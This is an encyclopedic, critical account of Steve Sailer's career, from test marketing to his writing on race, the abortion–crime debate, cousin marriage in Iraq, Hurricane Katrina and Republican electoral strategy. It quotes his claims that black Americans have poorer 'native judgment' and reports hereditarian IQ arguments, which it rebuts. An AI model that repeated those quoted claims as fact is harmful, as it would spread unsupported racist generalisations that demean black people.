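# Steve Sailer: a career from marketing research to iSteve, Taki's Magazine and Substack

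## From marketing research to journalism, 1980 to 2000

Steve Sailer (born 1958) is an American opinion writer who covers race, intelligence, immigration, crime and elections, along with films, sport and golf courses. He has published mostly online, on his blog iSteve and in small right-wing outlets. Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a much-disputed book on intelligence and social class, wrote in the Claremont Review of Books that Sailer "consistently tells you things you didn't know", and found no animus toward black or Latino Americans in his collected essays. Helen Andrews argues in Compact's *Behind Steve Sailer's Rise* that journalists read him widely and are afraid to cite him. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, calls him a white supremacist, and many scholars who study the far right regard "human biodiversity", the phrase he popularised,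 as a euphemism for scientific racism. Sailer denies being a racist or a white nationalist. He calls his politics "citizenism", the view that policy should put the interests of current citizens ahead of those of foreigners.

Sailer earned a BA in economics, history and management at Rice University in 1980 and an MBA at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1982, concentrating on finance and marketing. By his own count, he then spent eighteen years in marketing research.

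### Supermarket test markets

If a company's sales rise after it increases its advertising, that is weak evidence that the advertising worked, because companies tend to advertise when they already expect good sales. *Case Studies in Advertising*, a marketing text, makes this the first thing to ask about any campaign. An experiment can show whether the advertising caused the sales, and in 1980 Information Resources, Inc. launched BehaviorScan, a service that ran such experiments on shoppers in small cities. McGraw Hill's *High-Tech Market Experiments*, a textbook note, credits the company with pioneering "single-source data", which records both the advertisements a household received and the goods it bought.

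In *Data You Can Believe In* (2013), Sailer recalled working on BehaviorScan's Procter & Gamble account from 1983 to 1985, when the service followed about 30,000 volunteers. He described the method more fully in *The Emperor's New Ads* (Taki's Magazine, 2017), where he thinly disguised the names, calling BehaviorScan "BehaviorCheck" and the client "G&Z".

The company bought laser scanners for every supermarket in eight cities, each of which had eight to twelve. In return, cashiers scanned an identity card whenever a member of the volunteer panel checked out, which gave the company a list of everything that household bought. A box on the family's television recorded the channel second by second and allowed the company to send different commercials to individual houses. Analysts formed two groups of households that had bought equal amounts of, say, toothpaste over the previous year. For the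 next year, one group saw the usual number of toothpaste commercials and the other saw twice as many. Both groups shopped in the same stores at the same prices, so any difference in their purchases was probably due to the commercials.

In an invented example, each group has 2,500 households and bought 10,000 tubes in the year before the test. During the test, the control group buys 10,200 tubes and the group with double advertising buys 10,400. The control group's increase shows that 200 of the second group's 400 additional tubes would have sold anyway. The extra commercials account for at most the other 200, about 2 percent, and an analyst still has to check whether a gap of that size could arise by chance. If each tube earns a dollar of profit and the extra airtime costs a dollar per household, the company has spent $2,500 to earn $200.

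Such results were common. Leonard Lodish and colleagues pooled 389 BehaviorScan tests in *How T.V. Advertising Works* (1995) and found that raising a brand's advertising budget relative to its competitors generally did not increase sales. Changing the commercials' content or where they ran was more likely to do so.

Sailer's recollection fits this. He helped write white papers on the firm's accumulated tests, and says the extra spending paid off mainly when a brand had something new to advertise, such as a better ingredient. For one famous product with a long-running slogan, the firm compared households that saw more, less or the standard amount of advertising, and found no difference in sales. He then proposed that the client pay for tests of *lower* budgets, arguing that $5 million of testing might save $50 million or more. His contacts replied that no brand manager had ever been promoted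 for cutting his own budget. Three decades later, he presented this in Taki's Magazine as a story about sensible people who prefer not to check a belief they live by. The account is his own and flatters him, but the published tests support its main facts.

### National Review and the human biodiversity group

Sailer began contributing to the conservative magazine *National Review* in the 1990s, while he still worked in marketing and John O'Sullivan was the magazine's editor. The magazine dropped him in 1997 by some accounts and in 1998 by others. O'Sullivan continued to promote him, and in an October 1999 cover story in the magazine he grouped Sailer with Murray and the law professor John McGinnis as "evolutionary conservatives". A bout with cancer had made Sailer reconsider his career, and by then he was close to leaving business for full-time journalism.

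In the late 1990s he also founded the Human Biodiversity Institute, which consisted largely of an invitation-only email list. His website described the list as a discussion group "for top scientists and public intellectuals". Members discussed inherited differences between people, including differences between races and sexes and in sexual orientation. In 2003 the Southern Poverty Law Center named among its members Murray, the psychologists J. Philippe Rushton and Kevin MacDonald, the sex researchers J. Michael Bailey and Ray Blanchard, and Gregory Cochran, who writes on evolution and disease. The psychologist Steven Pinker was also an early member. The members held quite different views, and belonging to the list is little evidence of what any of them believed. Murray confirms that he met Sailer through the group in 1999. In a 2021 study of how white nationalists use genetics, Aaron Panofsky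 and colleagues described the wider human biodiversity movement as an effort to collect and produce hereditarian ideas about race and spread them online.

The anthropologist Jonathan Marks also used the phrase as the title of his 1995 book *Human Biodiversity*, in which he argued that human variation does not divide naturally into races.

Hereditarianism is the view that genes explain much of the difference in traits such as intelligence. Studies of twins and adopted children provide good support for this view when it is applied to individuals within one population. The disputed claim is that genetic differences also cause a substantial part of the gap in average IQ scores between racial groups, for example between black and white Americans. In a 2005 review, Rushton and Arthur Jensen defended a model in which genes account for about half of that gap. Murray's defence of Sailer rests on the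 existence of the gap, which is well documented, but its cause is disputed.

Critics reply that the evidence about individuals does not carry over to groups. In the standard illustration, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970, one handful of seed from a mixed bag is planted in rich soil and another in poor soil. Because the soil within each plot is uniform, differences in height between its plants come from their genes, but the difference between the two plots' averages comes entirely from the soil. Black and white Americans have grown up with different wealth, schooling, neighbourhoods and exposure to lead, and the IQ gap between them has changed over time. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on white Americans since 1972. Geneticists add that most human genetic variation lies within populations and that a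 label such as "black" groups people of very different ancestry. They also say that DNA-based predictors of schooling or test scores, built mostly from people of European descent, are less accurate in other populations and partly reflect environment.

Hereditarians answer that many small genetic differences together identify a person's continental ancestry quite reliably, so racial labels do reflect something biological. They also point out that the gap in test scores persists among children whose parents have similar incomes. Neither point shows that genes cause the gap. Telling ancestries apart does not show which of them, if any, carries more of the variants that raise test scores, and families with equal incomes can still differ greatly in wealth, schools and neighbourhood. Nobody has identified genetic differences that would account for the gap, and most geneticists who have addressed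 the genetic explanation consider it unsupported.

### The Slate debate on abortion and crime

In the summer of 1999, the *Chicago Tribune* reported on an unpublished paper by Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, and John Donohue, a law professor. They proposed that legal abortion in the 1970s had helped reduce crime in the 1990s. That August, the online magazine Slate hosted an email debate between Levitt and Sailer on the question.

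Levitt had once dropped the idea himself. He told Dubner, his later co-author, in Dubner's radio programme *Abortion and Crime, Revisited* that he had considered only that fewer births would mean fewer criminals. Donohue added that unwanted children commit more crime as adults, and that legal abortion reduced their number. In *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, Donohue and Levitt (2001) reported that crime fell first in the five states that allowed abortion in 1970, and fell further in states where abortion was common. They credited abortion with as much as half of the recent drop.

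Sailer argued that if the theory held, the first children born after the legalisation of abortion should have been unusually law-abiding teenagers. Sailer (2005) reprinted the FBI figures from his opening entry. The murder rate of 14- to 17-year-olds in 1993, who were born from 1975 to 1979, was 3.6 times that of 14- to 17-year-olds in 1984, who were born before legalisation, though in other tabulations the rise is closer to threefold. Over the same years the rate for people aged 25 and over fell by 6 percent. The declines also came in the wrong order for the theory. Murder had been falling among 35- to 49-year-olds since the early 1980s, while the rate for the youngest group was at its worst in 1993 and 1994.

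Sailer also noted that black women had about three times the abortion rate of white women, so the theory seemed to predict the largest improvement among black teenagers. Instead, the homicide rate of black males aged 14 to 17 rose 5.1 times. Levitt answered that race was not an integral part of the story, and later added that race stops mattering for every crime except homicide once one controls for income, family structure, teenage motherhood and city living. Sailer pointed out that the 2001 paper included a calculation by race, which raised the predicted fall in homicide from 5.4 to 8.9 percent.

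Sailer's own explanation was that the arrival of crack cocaine set off violence among young dealers and that crack's decline ended the violence. This was an odd position for a hereditarian, as he acknowledged in his closing entry for Slate, where he joked that he was arguing for "that staple of genteel liberal commentary, Cultural Forces".

In *Does Abortion Prevent Crime?*, Sailer (2014) reposted Levitt's reply on his blog after Slate had dropped both men's names from its copy. Levitt agreed that crack had raised youth crime, but said it could explain away the abortion result only if crime then fell by more than it had risen and crack hit hardest in the states with high abortion rates. He found neither. A state where murder had risen by 10 percent in the crack years, 1985 to 1991, could expect a drop of 2.6 percent over the following six years, about a fifth of what Sailer's explanation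 required. The correlation between a state's abortion rate in the 1970s and its rise in crime during the crack years ranged from –0.32 to +0.09, depending on the crime. Levitt predicted that crime would keep falling slowly for 10 to 15 years, and would fall more in the high-abortion states.

Sailer answered that the theory did not fit even past crime rates, since the murder rate for 14- to 17-year-olds was still 94 percent higher in 1997 than in 1984. He suggested that legalising abortion might have failed to reduce crime because it made people more careless about pregnancy, especially the very poor. By Levitt's own figures, 60 to 75 percent of the fetuses aborted in the 1970s would never have been conceived had abortion stayed illegal. Sailer also thought legalisation relieved boyfriends of the duty to marry. He expected a new drug to start another crime wave, but did not say when.

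Levitt and Sailer were answering different questions. Levitt's claim concerned how much crime there would have been without legal abortion, which the national murder rate alone cannot show. If, hypothetically, crack alone would have quadrupled the teenage murder rate and abortion cut the result by a tenth, the rate would have risen to 3.6 times its earlier level, as Sailer found. His comparison rules out an effect large enough to be visible despite crack, which is probably how many newspaper readers understood the theory, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. No one could test abortion law in a controlled experiment like BehaviorScan's, so researchers compared states instead. States such as New York and Utah differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of abortion hard to isolate.

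Levitt later changed his position on crack. *Further Evidence that Legalized Abortion Lowered Crime* (Donohue and Levitt, 2003) argued that crack had hit the early-legalising, high-abortion states harder and earlier, which is close to the assumption Levitt had rejected in the debate. The paper concluded that crack had hidden part of abortion's effect in reducing crime. That is plausible for the years when the epidemic was growing, but for the years when it was receding, the same fact makes Sailer's explanation more plausible, because crime would drop fastest where crack had been worst.

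The hardest blow to the paper came from two economists then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Foote and Goetz (2008), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, whose first version circulated in 2005, re-examined the 2001 paper's final test, which compared people of different ages in the same state and year. In simplified form the test was:

log(arrests) = β × abortion rate + state-by-age effects + age-by-year effects + state-by-year effects + error

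Here β measures how arrests in an age group change with the abortion rate around the time of its birth. The state-by-year effects absorb anything that affected everyone in a given state and year, such as crack in New York in 1991. Donohue and Levitt described these effects in their text but left them out of the computation. Including them cut the estimates by more than half. Foote and Goetz then objected to counting total arrests, because a smaller generation has fewer arrests even if each member is just as prone to crime. Testing a claim about unwantedness therefore requires arrests per person. With that change, the estimates fell to practically zero. They also found that abortion and crime rates were already correlated across states before 1985, when the children in question were too young to have caused the correlation.

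Donohue and Levitt (2006), in *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime*, admitted the omission "with great embarrassment" but defended the finding. When they corrected it, the estimate for violent crime shrank from –0.028 to –0.013 but remained statistically significant. They blamed the disappearance of the per-person result on poor abortion data, which ignored women who crossed state lines for an abortion and young people who had moved since birth. They reported that better data restored the effect. Foote and Goetz also used that data and got –0.021 for violent crime, but the result was no longer significant with a margin of error they considered more appropriate. They found no effect for property crime.

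In *I'm Shocked, Shocked to See This*, Sailer (2005) took the news from Boston as support for his "simpleminded little graphs", and he has since described the coding mistake as fatal. That is too strong, because the mistake affected one of several tests and halved its result, and the change to arrests per person removed the rest. He had nonetheless been an early and serious critic, and the economists had treated him as one, thanking him for comments in the acknowledgements of *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime* alongside others including the Nobel laureates Gary Becker and James Heckman.

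Levitt's forecast did well. Violent crime per person fell by another 36.8 percent between 1997 and 2014. In *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime over the Last Two Decades*, Donohue and Levitt (2019) reran their original tests on those years and found that violent crime had fallen about 21 percentage points more in the early-legalising states than elsewhere. They estimated that abortion had reduced crime by 45 percent in all, out of a total fall of 50 to 55 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported this as 45 percent *of the decline*, which badly understates abortion's estimated share. Levitt told Dubner that the figures implied 80 or 90 percent of the decline, and that so large a number almost gave him pause. It should, because it leaves very little for prisons, police and the end of crack, which he had himself given much of the credit for the fall in the 1990s. Theodore Joyce,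 an economist at Baruch College and a long-standing critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the story "doesn't add up".

Other research has supported each side. Jessica Wolpaw Reyes, an economist at Amherst College, studied whether removing lead from petrol reduced crime and found that accounting for lead barely changed the estimated effect of abortion. Randi Hjalmarsson, Andreea Mitrut and Cristian Pop-Eleches studied Romania, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Abortion Might Not Cut Crime Rates After All* reported. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 and a new government lifted the ban in 1989, so they could compare people born a few months apart on either side of each change. They found that access to abortion reduced the number of crimes only by reducing the number of people, and that the crime rate among those born hardly changed. Romania differs from the United States, but its sudden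 changes of law provide a cleaner test than differences between American states, and the result is evidence against the theory's best-known claim, that abortion lowers the crime rate.

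## Reporter, columnist and blogger, 2000 to 2013

Sailer became a full-time journalist in 2000 and moved from Chicago back to California. He reported for United Press International (UPI), an American news agency that was by then much smaller than its old rival, the Associated Press. John O'Sullivan, his former editor at *National Review*, ran UPI for part of this period.

Much of his UPI work concerned research on human differences. In an interview published by UPI (2002), he asked Steven Pinker whether genetic determinism, if true, would mean that the Nazis were right. Pinker replied that genetic determinism was not true, and that it was fairer to treat people on their individual merits than to prejudge them by statistics about their race or sex. When the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities that year, Sailer wrote that 2 to 3 percent of white Americans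 and 10 to 12 percent of black Americans scored 70 or below on IQ tests, the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

He was soon writing for VDARE as well. The Southern Poverty Law Center dates his contributions from the early 2000s. Peter Brimelow, an English-born financial journalist who wrote the anti-immigration book *Alien Nation* (1995), founded the website in 1999 and named it after Virginia Dare, the first English child born in the Americas. Like Sailer, Brimelow had lost his place at *National Review* in the late 1990s. VDARE campaigned for much less immigration and published white nationalists such as Jared Taylor alongside well-known conservatives such as Pat Buchanan and Ann Coulter. Brimelow acknowledged publishing white nationalists but denied that the site was white nationalist. VDARE suspended operations in July 2024. Brimelow told RealClearInvestigations, for *Why Is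 New York's AG Targeting a Castle in West Virginia* (2025), that the legal costs of an investigation by New York's attorney general had forced him to suspend it. The attorney general later sued, accusing him and his wife of enriching themselves from the charity that ran the site.

Buchanan, the columnist Taki Theodoracopulos and the editor Scott McConnell founded *The American Conservative* in 2002 for conservatives who opposed the coming war in Iraq. Sailer reviewed films for the magazine and wrote essays on politics and his hobbies. In one essay, Sailer (2005) argued that golf course design is an art. His own site, iSteve.com, was running by January 2003, when the magazine printed its address under his name. The site held an archive of his articles and a blog, where he posted several times a day and often included readers' letters. By the early 2010s he also had a weekly column in *Taki's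 Magazine*, Theodoracopulos's online publication.

### "Cousin Marriage Conundrum"

Two months before the United States invaded Iraq, Sailer published *Cousin Marriage Conundrum* in The American Conservative. Supporters of the war cited Germany and Japan after 1945 as proof that America could turn a defeated dictatorship into a democracy. Sailer expected this to fail in Iraq because Iraqis so often married their relatives. A 1986 study of 4,500 married patients and staff at Baghdad hospitals found that 46 percent were married to a first or second cousin, and a smaller survey in 1989 found 53 percent. In most of Europe the share was little more than 1 percent.

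He began with property, arguing that if a herdsman marries his son to his younger brother's daughter, the couple's son is a grandson of both brothers. The herd then stays undivided, and the brothers have less reason to quarrel over it.

Sailer then drew on William Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection, which holds that evolution favours helping relatives because they carry copies of one's own genes, and favours it more strongly the closer the relationship. Sailer argued that cousin marriage makes relatives closer because they are related by several routes at once. Suppose the herdsman's son and niece marry outsiders and each couple has one child. The herdsman's relatedness is 1/4 to his grandchild and 1/8 to his niece's child. If the son and niece marry each other instead and have one child, his relatedness to that child is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The total is the same, but it is concentrated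 in one person, and the family has gained no in-laws from outside.

Sailer concluded that whatever an official gives to his relatives is unavailable to everyone else, so a society of tightly bound clans will have nepotism in government, soldiers who do not trust other units to cover them and little loyalty to the nation. Saddam Hussein, who had married his first cousin, filled important posts with relatives from his home town. Sailer saw many smaller groups with their own feuds among Iraq's Kurds, Sunnis and Shi'ites, and he compared Iraqis to the Hatfields and McCoys, two feuding Appalachian families.

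He had been more cautious three months earlier. In an article that UPI carried on 2 October 2002, he wrote that the link between inbreeding and politics was "much less studied and thus more speculative" than the medical risks. He reused much of the article in the essay but left out that warning. In both versions, he relied on the political scientist Frank Salter for the idea that shared genes make Arabs more loyal to family than to nation. Salter called it his "hunch" and added that "it's bound to be a factor".

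Pinker selected the essay for *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2004*, which he edited. A 2018 blog post, *Steve Sailer in Best American Science*, objected that the essay "isn't really about science", and most of it is about politics and custom. In December 2006, during Iraq's civil war, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, *Why cousin marriage matters in Iraq*, quoted Sailer on nepotism and blamed clan loyalty for undermining President Bush's aims.

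Later research supports part of the argument. In *Science* in 2019, Jonathan Schulz and colleagues studied the medieval Catholic Church's campaign against cousin marriage, which Sailer had also mentioned. They found that populations with longer exposure to the Western Church had weaker extended families and were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The pattern also appeared within Europe and among the children of immigrants. Within Italy, people in provinces where cousin marriage had been more common gave less blood and used more cash, which suggests less trust in strangers and institutions. These are correlations, and regions differ in many other ways, but the findings fit Sailer's claim that close kinship can hinder wider cooperation.

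Schulz and colleagues, however, attribute the pattern to customs and institutions, not to extra shared genes. One of Sailer's own examples suggests they are right. He noted that Hindus in southern India marry relatives about as often as Muslims in the Middle East do, and that some marry their nieces, who are genetically twice as close as first cousins. If shared genes were the cause, southern India should be especially hard to govern. Yet it has been part of a working democracy since 1947, and by most measures its states are better run than those of northern India, where Hindu custom generally forbids such marriages. The difference may lie in who marries whom. In Iraq the ideal match is with the daughter of a father's brother, which keeps the marriage inside the clan, while southern Indian marriages usually join separate lineages. Japan, one of Sailer's two models of a nation without inbreeding,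 also fits his argument poorly. Postwar surveys in Hiroshima and Nagasaki found that several percent of marriages were between relatives, far fewer than in Iraq but well above the usual European rate.

Cousin marriage also poorly explains the violence in Iraq after the invasion. The violence peaked in 2006 and 2007, fell sharply in 2008 and rose again with the Islamic State in 2014, while marriage customs changed very little. The Kurdish north stayed much calmer than Baghdad, although cousin marriage is common there too. The occupying power's decisions fit the timing better. In May 2003 it dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs, which left hundreds of thousands of men with military training and no income. Sailer himself complained on his blog in 2005 that the soldiers had been sent home without pay and "sat around dreaming up ways to kill us".

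The worst fighting was between Sunnis and Shi'ites, groups much larger than any clan. In *A Lieutenant Colonel writes from Iraq*, Sailer (2007) printed a letter from an American who advised an Iraqi brigade. The adviser thought the essay was "right on the money" but that sectarianism was a bigger problem than tribalism, though the two were related. Stanley Kurtz, a conservative anthropologist who had also raised the subject before the war, wrote in National Review's *Kissing Cousins in Iraq* that a middle class that owed its advancement to education could overcome the barrier kinship posed to democracy. Sailer was right that the war's supporters had given too little thought to Iraqi society. But many opponents of the war made the same forecast for other reasons, so its accuracy is weak evidence for his explanation.

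### Citizenism

The essay also dealt with immigration to Europe, where family reunification laws let a man bring in a nephew by marrying him to his daughter. Sailer described the pressure this put on daughters to accept. He joined the two subjects in the slogan "Invade the World, Invite the World", his summary of what leaders in both parties wanted: wars to remake foreign countries and high immigration from them. The slogan described Bush and Senator John McCain well, but was less accurate about the many Democrats who favoured immigration and had opposed the Iraq war.

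Sailer called his alternative citizenism. He argued that a government owes a duty to its existing citizens, whatever their race, just as a company's managers owe a duty to its current shareholders and not to everyone who might like to buy shares.

Critics objected from opposite directions. Economists and philosophers who favour open borders reply that foreigners' welfare matters too, and that moving to a rich country can multiply a poor worker's income. Jared Taylor argued in an exchange on VDARE that white Americans could not safely ignore race while other groups organised around it. A person can also accept citizenism without accepting Sailer's view of immigration. A 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences found that immigration had little long-run effect on the overall wages of native-born Americans, with losses most likely among earlier immigrants and people who had not finished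 high school. A citizenist could therefore reasonably conclude that the country should admit more skilled workers.

### The Hurricane Katrina column

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and levee failures flooded most of New Orleans. Tens of thousands of people, most of them black and many of them poor, waited days for rescue while television reported looting, rape and sniping. On 3 September VDARE published Sailer's *Racial Reality And The New Orleans Nightmare* (2005). He blamed both what he called "unmentionable racial reality" and incompetence at every level of government, citing the flooded school buses that the state's plan had assigned to evacuation. He argued that the city's motto, "Let the good times roll", was especially risky for black Americans because "they tend to possess poorer native judgment than members of better-educated groups", and that they therefore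 needed "stricter moral guidance from society". He contrasted New Orleans with Kobe in Japan, where there was little looting after the 1995 earthquake.

Two days later John Podhoretz, a neoconservative columnist, called the passage "shockingly racist and paternalistic" and the most disgusting sentence yet written about Katrina in a post on *National Review*'s website. The libertarian journalist Radley Balko called the column a "vile screed". Michelle Malkin, a conservative commentator who admired much of Sailer's work, also rejected the claim. John Derbyshire, a *National Review* writer, defended Sailer.

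On his blog, Sailer (2005) dismissed these responses as "point-and-sputter", outrage without facts or logic. He complained that Malkin had left out the words "tend to", and she corrected the quotation. He said he had only applied to the disaster what Charles Murray had just published on race and IQ in *Commentary*, the magazine that Podhoretz's father had edited for decades. He argued that low IQ and poor judgment are correlated, and that officials who refused to consider group differences would therefore plan badly and people would die. In another post, he called the evacuees "our fellow citizens" and said they should be given paid work as soon as they were fit for it.

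This reply does not defend the most contested word, "native". A gap in average test scores does not show that black Americans are born with worse judgment. The words "tend to" do not justify the recommendation either, because Sailer went from a claim about an average to a prescription for the whole group. To support his case, he quoted Pinker's remark from their 2002 interview that people are "better off with the truth", but in the same interview Pinker objected to judging individuals by the statistics of their race.

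The comparison with Kobe was also unfair. The earthquake came without warning and caught people of every class at home, but in New Orleans most residents with cars and money had left before the storm. Sailer assumed as much himself when he guessed that 15 to 20 percent of those left behind had IQs below 70. The people who remained went days without enough food or water.

Many reports of violence were false. Sailer had written that black people were doing "the vast majority of the looting, raping, sniping", and predicted that later accounts would play the violence down. Looting was extensive, but by late September the *Times-Picayune*, the city's newspaper, had found that officials expecting some 200 bodies at the Superdome, the largest shelter, recovered six. Four people had died of natural causes, one of an overdose and one in an apparent suicide. A congressional inquiry concluded in 2006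 that exaggerated reports of violence had hampered the relief effort. WORLD's *Fatal flaws* had already made that complaint about the press. One of Sailer's readers described something similar in Mississippi, where a congressman had complained that federal officials would not release supplies without a National Guard escort, for fear of riots that never came. Fear of black residents was also a danger. On 4 September police officers shot six unarmed black people on the city's Danziger Bridge, killing two.

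### America's Half-Blood Prince

The VDARE Foundation published Sailer's first book, *America's Half-Blood Prince*, in 2008, while Barack Obama was running for president. The book is a close reading of Obama's 1995 memoir, *Dreams from My Father: A Story of Race and Inheritance*. Sailer argued that the memoir contradicts the view of many admirers that Obama, the son of a white American mother and a Kenyan father, had moved beyond race. In his reading, Obama, raised mostly in Hawaii by his mother and her parents, spent his youth trying to prove that he was black enough, and black nationalism shaped his politics.

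The memoir does show a young man preoccupied with race, and Sailer read it more attentively than most political reporters did, but his larger claim is harder to sustain. In the book, Obama takes black nationalism seriously, especially its promise of self-respect, but concludes that it fails as a practical programme because black and white Americans have to live together. Obama's presidency fits that conclusion better than it fits Sailer's thesis. He generally preferred measures open to everyone, such as wider health insurance, and black critics including the philosopher Cornel West complained that he did too little specifically for black Americans.

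### The dispute over labels

The Southern Poverty Law Center and the *Columbia Journalism Review* have described Sailer as a white supremacist or white nationalist. The Center protested in 2008 when CNN used him as a source for its series *Black in America*. In its profile of VDARE, it calls him "a proponent of scientific racism". The profile also quotes a 2021 column in which he asked whether it was racist to dismiss anti-white rhetoric as harmless because black Americans could not organise "something really bad". Critics also cite the Katrina column, the white nationalists who also wrote for VDARE, and his remark that white identity politics had failed to develop mainly because more Jews opposed it than wanted it. Mainstream writers nevertheless used his work. The *New York Times* columnists David Brooks and John Tierney cited him approvingly in 2004, according to the Center for Genetics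 and Society's *Highly Placed Media Racists* (2014).

Sailer answers that he is a citizenist. White nationalists want white people to act politically as a race, and some want a separate white state. Under citizenism, a black citizen has the same claim on the government as a white one. Taylor's objections to citizenism suggest that white nationalists see the difference too. Sailer also says he is describing facts, not ranking people's worth.

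That is a reasonable reply to the charge of white nationalism, though many people doubt it because of his two decades at VDARE and his advice that Republicans pursue white voters. It concerns whom the government should serve, so it does not answer the charge of scientific racism, which is about his claims regarding black people's abilities. He has presented inborn racial differences in judgment as fact, though the evidence does not establish them.

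In 2017 he told *New York* magazine that he had become "the voice of reason and moderation", with open white nationalists to his right and liberals to his left. The magazine's writers disagreed, calling him a perceptive thinker whose views on race belonged to "the more resentful end of white opinion". *Steve Sailer's Moment*, in The American Conservative, quotes their description with approval.

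## The Unz Review, Trump's election and rationalist blogs, 2014 to 2023

Sailer ran iSteve on Google's free Blogspot service until 2014, when he moved it to the Unz Review, a website Ron Unz had launched in November 2013. Unz made a fortune in financial software, ran for governor of California as a Republican in 1994, and sponsored the 1998 ballot measure that ended most bilingual teaching in the state's schools. He also published The American Conservative from 2007 to 2013.

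At first the Unz Review published left-wing and right-wing critics of American foreign policy alongside writers on race. It became much more extreme. Unz began publishing his own articles denying the Holocaust, and the site hosts *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century*, a 1976 book that also denies it. The site has also reprinted articles by Andrew Anglin, who founded the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer. Sailer did not take up Unz's Holocaust denial, but he kept his blog there until he moved to Substack in 2024.

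iSteve changed little after the move. Sailer's posts usually quoted a newspaper article at length and added a few sentences about what he thought it had left out. He had settled on this format years before. Sailer (2009), for example, wrote about a lawsuit by a mostly white group of firefighters against New Haven, which had discarded a promotion exam because too few minority candidates did well on it. He quoted the federal "four-fifths rule" and explained it with an example. If 50 percent of white candidates pass a test, at least 40 percent of each minority group must pass too, or the employer has to justify the test. He added that many employers avoid the expense of justifying a test by imposing quotas on themselves. The post drew 119 comments, while threads at the Unz Review often ran to several hundred.

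His weekly column in Taki's Magazine was longer than his blog posts and kept to one subject, such as a new book, a film or his years in test marketing. He often tried out an argument on the blog first.

The blog's best-known effect on the news came within months of the move. On 19 November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published an account by Sabrina Rubin Erdely of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. The journalist Richard Bradley questioned it on his personal blog, and Sailer added his own doubts in the comments. When he returned a few days later, he was still the only commenter, and on 29 November he linked to Bradley's post from iSteve. Helen Andrews argues in Compact that this link set off the scrutiny that discredited the story, and guesses that without it the public would have gone on believing that something of the kind had happened. The sceptical articles she lists, in Reason,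 Slate and the *Washington Post*, all date from December. But a Slate podcast had already pressed Erdely about whether she had contacted the accused men, and the *Post* had started asking about her sources. The *Post*'s reporting showed that the central details were false. Sailer probably hastened the collapse, but it is much less clear that the story would have survived without him.

### The Sailer Strategy

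In November 2000, while George W. Bush and Al Gore were still contesting Florida, VDARE published Sailer's column "GOP Future Depends on Winning Larger Share of the White Vote". Sailer thought Republicans should focus on white voters, while most commentators believed the party had to win more minority voters or decline as the white share of the population fell.

His argument depends on how much each group contributes to a candidate's national vote, which is the group's share of all voters multiplied by the candidate's share of the group. According to exit polls, white voters made up 81 percent of the electorate in 2000, and 54 percent of them voted for Bush. They therefore supplied about 44 points of his 48 percent of the national vote. Three more points among white voters would have added 0.81 × 3, or 2.4 points nationally. Hispanics cast only 7 percent of the vote, so to gain as much from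 them Bush would have had to double his share, from 35 to about 70 percent. Sailer calculated that with 57 percent of the white vote, Bush would have won the Electoral College by 367 to 171.

Right Wing Watch, which monitors the American right for a liberal advocacy group, calls this a "whites-only" strategy and notes Sailer's point that the party could lose "every single nonwhite vote" and still win. Based on the 2000 figures, that would have required about 62 percent of white voters, roughly the share Ronald Reagan won in his 1984 landslide. The more practical version needed only a few extra percentage points. To get them, Sailer recommended restricting immigration, protecting American industry and appealing to national identity, which he expected to attract working-class white voters.

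He returned to the argument after almost every election. Republicans won the 2002 midterms with 53 percent of the two-party vote, which *Color of Election 2002* (Sailer, 2002) attributed to higher turnout and support among white voters. In *Should The GOP Undertake More Outreach To Minorities During Campaign 2004?*, Sailer (2004) took the "no" side of a magazine debate and admitted that his position "may initially strike you as lunatic". Throughout, he opposed Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist, who wanted to win over Hispanics. In 2011 Unz wrote in The American Conservative of a "Rove Strategy" and a "Sailer Strategy".

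In his essay, Unz also tested what he called the "Sailer Hypothesis", that white people vote more Republican where more of their neighbours are not white. Across the states, he found almost no correlation between the Hispanic share of the population and how white people voted. For the black share, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.70 depending on the election, The American Conservative reported. For the non-white share as a whole, it was small. The figure for the black share probably reflects the history of the South more than anything recent. Unz's results suggest that immigration by itself would not push white voters towards the Republicans. They could not show what would happen if a candidate campaigned on immigration, because no recent nominee had made it his main issue.

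Mitt Romney's defeat in 2012 seemed to prove Sailer wrong, since Romney won white voters by 59 to 39 percent and still lost. Resurgent Republic, a group close to the party's leadership, concluded that Republicans had "run out of persuadable white voters", in a statement that iSteve's *The Great White Hope* (2014) reproduced. The Republican National Committee's review of the defeat recommended immigration reform and more outreach to Hispanics. In *GOP’s Problem Is Low White Share*, Sailer (2013) went through the results by state, since states decide the Electoral College, and argued that Romney had won too few white votes and that immigration reform would not help.

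National exit polls, the kind of data Sailer used, allow a rough test:

| Year | White share of voters | White vote, Republican–Democrat | Republican share of Hispanic vote | Republican margin, national vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 81% | 54–42 | 35% | –0.5 | Bush |
| 2004 | 77% | 58–41 | 44% | +2.4 | Bush |
| 2012 | 72% | 59–39 | 27% | –3.9 | Obama |
| 2016 | 71% | 57–37 | 28% | –2.1 | Trump |
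| 2020 | 67% | 58–41 | 32% | –4.5 | Biden |
| 2024 | 71% | 57–42 | 46% | +1.5 | Trump |

The 2004 election fits Sailer's arithmetic well. Bush gained four points among white voters, enough to raise his share of the national vote by about three points, and it rose by just under three. He also did better among Hispanics, though the exit poll's figure of 44 percent is probably a few points too high.

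Donald Trump's victory in 2016 is the strategy's most famous success, but it did not happen quite as the original column proposed. The column had told Republicans to raise their share of the white vote, and Trump's share was slightly lower than Romney's. He gained about five points among white voters without a college degree and lost about eight among white graduates. This helped him because white voters without degrees are especially numerous in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which no Republican had carried since the 1980s. Trump won the three states by a combined total of fewer than 80,000 votes, and with them the presidency, while losing the national vote. So Sailer was right that Republicans could win without immigration reform, and right about the working class.

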